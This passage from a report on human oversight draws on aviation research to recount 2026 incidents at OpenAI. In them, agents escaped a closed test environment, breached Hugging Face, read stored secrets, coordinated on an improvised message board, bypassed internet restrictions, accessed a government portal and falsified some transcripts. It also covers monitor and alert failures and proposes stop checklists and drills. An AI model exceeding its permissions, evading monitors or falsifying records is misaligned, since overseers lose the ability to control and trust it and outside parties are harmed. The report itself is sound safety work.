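The airline then surveyed its pilots, and Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) report the answers of the 239 who replied. Of these, 91 per cent had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 87 per cent felt better prepared for it and 39 per cent had used the method in a real event. Some of the events may have happened before the airline introduced the method or may have been too minor to need it, so the gap between 91 and 39 per cent does not show that most pilots forgot to use it. Startle and surprise are also common outside this airline. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, 95 per cent of 92 commercial, military and private pilots reported experiencing them.

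That the pilots felt better prepared does not show that they performed better, and nobody compared them with pilots who had not learned the method. Van Rooij had also co-written the study for EASA on which the airline based Reset, so he was evaluating a version of his own work.

The interviews also show that hindsight affected the pilots' own accounts. Several described how surprise had affected them, then said they had not used the method because they had not really been surprised. Once pilots know how an event ended, they may remember it as less confusing than it was. An airline that relies on their recollections to decide what to train could therefore underestimate how often its crews need help. It could check those recollections against flight data and cockpit observations, including those from flights the crew handled well.

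## Procedures and exercises for people who oversee AI systems

Doctors, benefits caseworkers and software engineers now supervise AI systems that are usually right, and they have to step in when the systems are wrong. None of the experiments described so far involved people checking an AI system's diagnoses or watching software that writes and runs its own code. Advice for these overseers therefore has to come largely from work in cockpits, ships and plants, and its usefulness depends on how similar the jobs are.

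### Two overseers and the six steps

An AI system might classify a fracture and suggest an operation, or recommend refusing a benefit claim, and the clinician or caseworker can typically overrule it. An engineer may instead oversee AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. The engineer has to stop agents that exceed their permissions, for example by reaching the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be closed. The table applies the six steps of a takeover to both kinds of job. Its entries are inferences from what the jobs involve.

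| Step | Clinician or caseworker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually unprompted, because a wrong recommendation looks like a right one | Often an alert, which may not show how serious the problem is |
| Stabilise | Hold the decision and keep the patient safe or the payment going | Pause the run |
| Diagnose | Assess the case again without the AI system | Work out what the agents did and what they reached |
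| Choose a procedure | Overrule, ask a colleague or gather more information | Stop one run, one type of test or all use of the model |
| Carry it out | Treat the patient or decide the claim | Stop the runs, withdraw access, save the records |
| Check the result | The outcome may take months to appear | Confirm that nothing is still running |

The time available to intervene varies widely in the first group. An endoscopist has a few seconds to spot a growth before the camera moves past it, while a surgeon planning an operation may have hours. A caseworker usually has until the decision letter goes out, and an appeal can still reverse the decision later. These estimates suggest that many clinicians and caseworkers would have time to read a checklist. They are more likely to fail because nothing prompts them to open it than because they run out of time.

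Whether overseers still practise the manual task depends on when they see the AI system's recommendation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) contrasts two trainee surgeons. One works out a diagnosis and then compares it with the AI system's, while the other sees the system's answer first. The second trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

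Checklists suit the engineer's job better than a pilot's, because an engineer who stops a test run can usually leave the agents' task undone, whereas a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft. Stopping a run is more like shutting down a pump, which follows a fixed sequence and has labelled controls. But if the agents run a service people depend on, such as a hospital's appointment system, someone has to do the work by hand once they are stopped. Even when stopping is easy, the engineer has to decide that it is necessary, and two incidents at the AI company OpenAI in 2026 show how long that can take.

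### The July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the times of the main alerts and responses.

| Date (UTC) | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
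|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had compromised it | They took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
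| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raised another alert | They began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | They stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

After the alert on 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. To prevent this, an engineer would have had to notice the alert, decide what to do and act in those 2 hours and 40 minutes. That is far longer than most takeover windows in aviation, and long enough to read almost any checklist.

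The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so it was already over by 19 July. Hugging Face found it independently. Five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face's announcement, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

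On 27 June, an alert sounded and responders traced it to the right test, but they judged that the run could continue. The failure was one of diagnosis or choice rather than of noticing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts they had dismissed correctly, which OpenAI has not published.

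On 5 July, responders repaired the damage they could see and restarted testing within two days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. A checklist could have helped, because the company already had the information the responders were missing. A step such as "ask other teams what they have seen from this model" takes a few minutes and is easy to forget during an outage.

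The only outside investigation does not establish how well people responded. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but not OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The times in the table therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

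METR's work shows how hard it is to diagnose such an incident. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not explain why many of the runs had ended early on 12 July. Three specialists had not fully understood the incident after six days, so an engineer on call cannot understand a similar one in half an hour. The engineer has to stop the agents before finding out what they were doing, much as a pilot sets pitch and power before working out which airspeed display is right.

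OpenAI already had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan. After the breach, it began adding rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who must take part in the response and who may decide to pause or stop a run. Monitoring software now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they are allowed to end the run. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

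These changes directly address the hesitation of 27 June by making pausing the default. OpenAI's plan of action also includes regular automated tests of its security controls, but it lists no exercises for the people who receive the alerts. Technical tests can show whether a stop command works, but not whether an engineer woken at night will use it.

The company also stopped work on a larger scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Managers made these decisions over days, with time to consult, so the pauses are little evidence of how well anyone could take over in an emergency.

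### The September stop

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the new rules, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system flagged the activity after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes later.

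The problem was therefore noticed quickly, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff eventually stopped it by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also attributes the delay to the failed automatic shutdown.

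This may be because staff took the absence of an automatic stop to mean that the system had classified the activity as harmless. Operators at Three Mile Island similarly misread a light that had gone out. OpenAI's published account does not establish what the reviewers were thinking or whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. If the rule did apply, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

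A better checklist or a rehearsal might have prevented the delay. The line "if the run has not stopped automatically, stop it by hand" would have covered this failure, if someone had thought to include it. A rehearsal in which the automatic stop failed might have revealed that the line was missing, but drills in which the stop always worked would have taught staff to wait for it.

Staff had misread other alerts too. In some cases, an agent's requests had reached outside services, but staff assumed it had failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it was looking for. They had checked whether the agent succeeded at its task when they needed to check whether it had crossed a boundary. Monitoring had also rated some cases as less severe than OpenAI expected.

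OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones and said it was revising its procedures for intervening. The two-and-a-half-hour delay did little known harm, but an agent doing something more damaging would have had just as long to continue.

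Some failures raise no useful alert. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal while looking for information on spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. An emergency checklist would not have helped in the weeks before the discovery, just as it did not help on the Royal Majesty. Scheduled reviews of past activity might have revealed the access sooner.

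### Is the task similar enough?

The case for borrowing from aviation and process control holds only if overseers of AI systems do a similar kind of task, lose skill in a similar way, and face failures that resemble each other enough to practise for.

People who oversee AI systems, like pilots, watch a mostly reliable system and rarely intervene. Griffiths and colleagues found a delay after less than one session of supervising automation, so there is reason to expect one in people who approve AI recommendations all day. The tasks are less alike once the overseer has noticed the problem. The caseworker and the engineer don't have to fly an aircraft, so the findings on hand flying are of little use to them.

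Clinicians and caseworkers are probably most like the deck officers who judged a ship's planned manoeuvres, since both groups can overrule good advice or accept bad advice. If the system is usually right, a doctor who rejects every recommendation is no safer than one who accepts them all.

When an engineer can pause a test with little disruption, an unnecessary pause wastes computing time and delays research, but failing to pause when needed may harm another company. This justifies a rule to pause when in doubt. The same rule would be a poor one for a surgeon with a bleeding patient, because pausing could also cause serious harm.

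### What studies of AI users have measured

Only some of the evidence behind claims that AI makes people lose their skills measures a loss. The clearest example of a measured loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Vaishya and Vaish cite a review which found that doctors detected fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when they stopped using AI after a period of working with it.

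The best-known study of whether using AI erodes doctors' skills is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced a detection tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The doctors were experienced, so trainees who had never learned the task cannot explain the drop.

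The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the tool, so something else that changed between the periods may have caused the drop. For example, the centres did more colonoscopies in total in the second period, and tired doctors may miss more. Even if the tool caused the drop, doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. A refresher would help less with that habit than with lost skill.

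Vaishya and Vaish describe an experiment in which clinicians became more accurate when an AI recommendation was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. People often cite this finding as deskilling too, but it shows the recommendation's immediate influence rather than a loss of skill. Someone whose skill is intact can still defer to a confident wrong answer, so the remedy may be to show the recommendation later instead of providing more practice.

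The closest evidence for engineers concerns skills that people never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The quiz came soon after the task, so it measured learning and not forgetting. It also tested knowledge, which did not always match performance at the simulated plant.

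Much of the rest is conjecture. In a survey cited in Vaishya and Vaish's editorial, surgeons and trainees worried about overreliance and weaker independent judgement, especially among the less experienced. Their concern is reasonable, but they were reporting a worry rather than an observed effect. The claim that trainees are the most vulnerable follows from how people learn, but the editorial offers no new data to support it.

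None of this provides a rate of decline for setting a training schedule. The average losses reported earlier came only from skills with a physical component, and the ability to read an alert or judge a benefit claim may fade faster or slower. AI overseers plausibly lose skills they don't use, but borrowing numbers from other sectors would give a false impression of precision.

### Failures that keep changing

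Drills work best when future failures share something with the ones people have practised. Pitot tubes kept icing up for decades, but AI models change much more often, so a team that repeatedly rehearses last year's incident may be preparing for a system that no longer exists. The main model in the July breach was an internal prototype, and OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident.

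General strategies, such as "pause, confirm the pause, then investigate," should remain useful for longer because they don't depend on which model is running or what it has done. They resemble the symptom-based procedures used at nuclear plants, and they fit the finding from Delft that varied practice prepared pilots better than repetition.

A harmful run may also look like ordinary work. An agent that searches files, tries passwords or contacts another computer might be doing what its task requires. OpenAI argues that when models work for long periods, overseers have to consider where a sequence of actions is heading as well as whether each action is allowed. Clinicians have a similar difficulty because a wrong AI recommendation reads as fluently as a right one. Aircraft failures can be misleading too, but they usually produce some sign, such as displays that disagree.

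The records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. A blocked pitot tube also gives a false reading, but it does not respond to what the crew are checking, as an agent might. An engineer therefore needs at least one source of information that the agents cannot alter, and practice in using it. The juice-factory experiments suggest that telling people about that source may not be enough.

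People who oversee AI systems also lack a validated simulator, one that researchers have shown to predict performance on the real job. Airlines have spent decades improving their simulators. A hospital that wants to rehearse the failure of a new diagnostic system usually has to build its own exercise, and has no evidence that people who do well in it will do well with patients. Engineers have an advantage because they can start a harmless run on their real equipment and practise stopping it with the real controls.

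General findings, such as the weakness of predictable drills, therefore transfer best. Findings about particular intervals, aids or scenarios need testing again on people who oversee AI systems before anyone relies on them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine and public benefits. Three of its articles deal with how people should oversee these systems. One of them, Article 13, requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to include clear and complete instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures that help people oversee it.

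The article does not require such instructions to list steps for each kind of failure or to be easy to follow under time pressure, so they are closer to a car manual than to an emergency checklist. A hospital that wanted a checklist would have to make its own from them.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. However, overseers who are aware of the bias may still be unable to resist it, and the article sets no test of whether they catch errors.

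Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Authority matters because a caseworker who sees that a recommendation is wrong cannot correct it if only a manager may overrule the system. OpenAI's decision to specify who may stop a run addresses the same problem.

None of the three articles requires exercises or specifies the number of training hours, the interval between refreshers, or how staff should demonstrate competence. A hospital could reasonably claim to comply by giving staff a course and a quiz, though a regulator might ask for more. The IMO code for autonomous ships goes a little further by extending a ship's drills to remote operators.

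These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices. A benefits office therefore has a little over a year to prepare its caseworkers, and many hospitals have nearly two years.

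These articles give the engineer less protection. The Act largely excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so the articles probably would not have covered the July and September runs. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's governance framework, written for those duties and for a Californian law, includes some internal uses of its models where the risk is that they evade oversight. But including a model in a risk assessment does not oblige anyone to rehearse stopping it.

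### Exercises so far

In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, provided for "safety drills" to test how the company would cope with an emergency. OpenAI's August account of its response to the breach mentions no such drill, so it doesn't show whether drills helped or would have helped.

Governments have held exercises too. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought officials and companies together for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary AI security incident. It held a second one that September. These exercises can show that two organisations disagree about who should call whom, a problem like the one between OpenAI's teams in May and July. But participants don't practise finding the right run on a screen, or deciding at three in the morning whether an alert justifies stopping a colleague's work.

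For clinicians, Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees diagnose and plan treatment without help. They also suggest giving trainees cases in which the AI system and an expert disagree, so that they practise accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They cite US aviation guidance on keeping up manual flying skills as a model. The proposal fits the evidence that people need to practise diagnosis, but Vaishya and Vaish report no trial of it in their editorial.

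### A worked plan for one on-call team

The following plan is inferred from other sectors and from the two OpenAI incidents, and nobody has tested it. It is for a team of eight engineers who take turns on call for AI agents in a closed test environment. Pausing a test does not harm customers, and the monitoring software sends an alert when an agent appears to cross a boundary.

The card should open automatically with the alert, so that the engineer does not have to look for it:

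1. Acknowledge the alert and note the time.
2. Pause the run. If it should have stopped automatically and has not, stop it by hand.
3. Confirm that it has stopped, using a record the agents cannot change.
4. Withdraw the agents' network access and credentials.
5. Save the records before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
6. Call the person who can order a wider stop, and ask other teams what they have seen from this model.
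7. Restart only when that person agrees in writing.

The order puts the action most likely to prevent harm near the top. It is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which gives staff up to 30 minutes to investigate before they have to pause, so it leads to more unnecessary pauses. If these become frequent, engineers may start to ignore alerts, and the team would have to improve the monitoring or go back to allowing a short investigation before pausing.

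A rough calculation shows that the team needs to practise deciding whether to stop more than it needs to practise the steps themselves. Suppose an engineer takes 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert, as the reviewer did in September, and 2 minutes for each of the other six steps. The total is 3 + (6 × 2) = 15 minutes. Half an hour of deliberation would bring it to 45 minutes, still far less than the 2 hours and 40 minutes between the July alert and the reading of OpenAI's secrets. Getting faster at the steps would save a few minutes, but hesitating over whether to stop could add hours. A future system might do damage much sooner, so the team should recalculate whenever the agents gain new abilities or access.

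The team should therefore use most of its practice time on the decision. Only the second step needs to be a memory item, in case the card fails to appear. The other steps can stay on the card, as long as engineers have used the controls recently enough to carry out those steps.

| Practice | Who and how often | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced alert from a staged run | Each engineer, every three months | Minutes from alert to confirmed stop; whether stopping was right |
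| Announced practice with the stop controls and access settings | Each engineer, every six months and after any change to the tools | Whether they complete it without help |
| Tabletop exercise on wider stops and telling outsiders | Whole team and its managers, once a year | Whether the right people get the information, and how long it takes |
| Review of past agent activity | Two engineers, every month | Boundary crossings that raised no alert, and their age |

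For the unannounced exercises, a colleague would start a harmless run that triggers a real-looking alert. The automatic stop should work in some scenarios and fail in others. Because OpenAI's staff misread cases in which an agent crosses a boundary but gets nothing useful, one scenario might involve such a case. Another should involve harmless activity that looks alarming, so that the team can see how often engineers pause unnecessarily and whether they recognise the false alarm afterwards.

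Some exercises should take place at night or during a busy shift. The colleague in charge has to watch throughout, end the exercise within an hour and call it off at once if a real alert arrives. With eight engineers, the schedule produces 32 staged alerts a year, or about one every 11 days. If real alerts are rare, staff may start to assume that every alert is an exercise, and the team should then run fewer exercises. The team should never tell engineers during an alert that it is only a test, because they would learn to wait for that message.

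The three-month interval is a guess, because no study has measured how quickly engineers lose the ability to make this decision. It has to be short partly because the models change. The team could learn more by randomly assigning half its engineers to practise every three months and half every six, then comparing their first attempts at a new scenario. A comparison of eight people could detect only a huge difference, so several teams or companies would need to combine their results.

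They could test the card in the same way. Some engineers would get only the card, some only the exercises and some both, and all would be tested on harmless runs. The main measure should be the time to a confirmed stop rather than the number of steps completed. The results also need to include unnecessary pauses, because an engineer who stopped at every alert would have excellent times.

A hospital would need a different balance, because the AI system's errors are harder for clinicians to notice and overruling the system can harm patients. The hospital's card could have just one instruction: write down your own diagnosis before opening the AI system's. Exercises could use past cases with known outcomes, in which most of the system's recommendations are right and a few are wrong. Staff would know it was an exercise, but not which cases contained an error. Planting errors in current patients'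 records would be more realistic but far too dangerous.

The hospital would record how often clinicians catch the wrong recommendations, how often they reject correct ones, and how accurate they are without the AI system. It should take the first measurements before introducing the system, or it will be unable to tell later whether its clinicians have lost skill.
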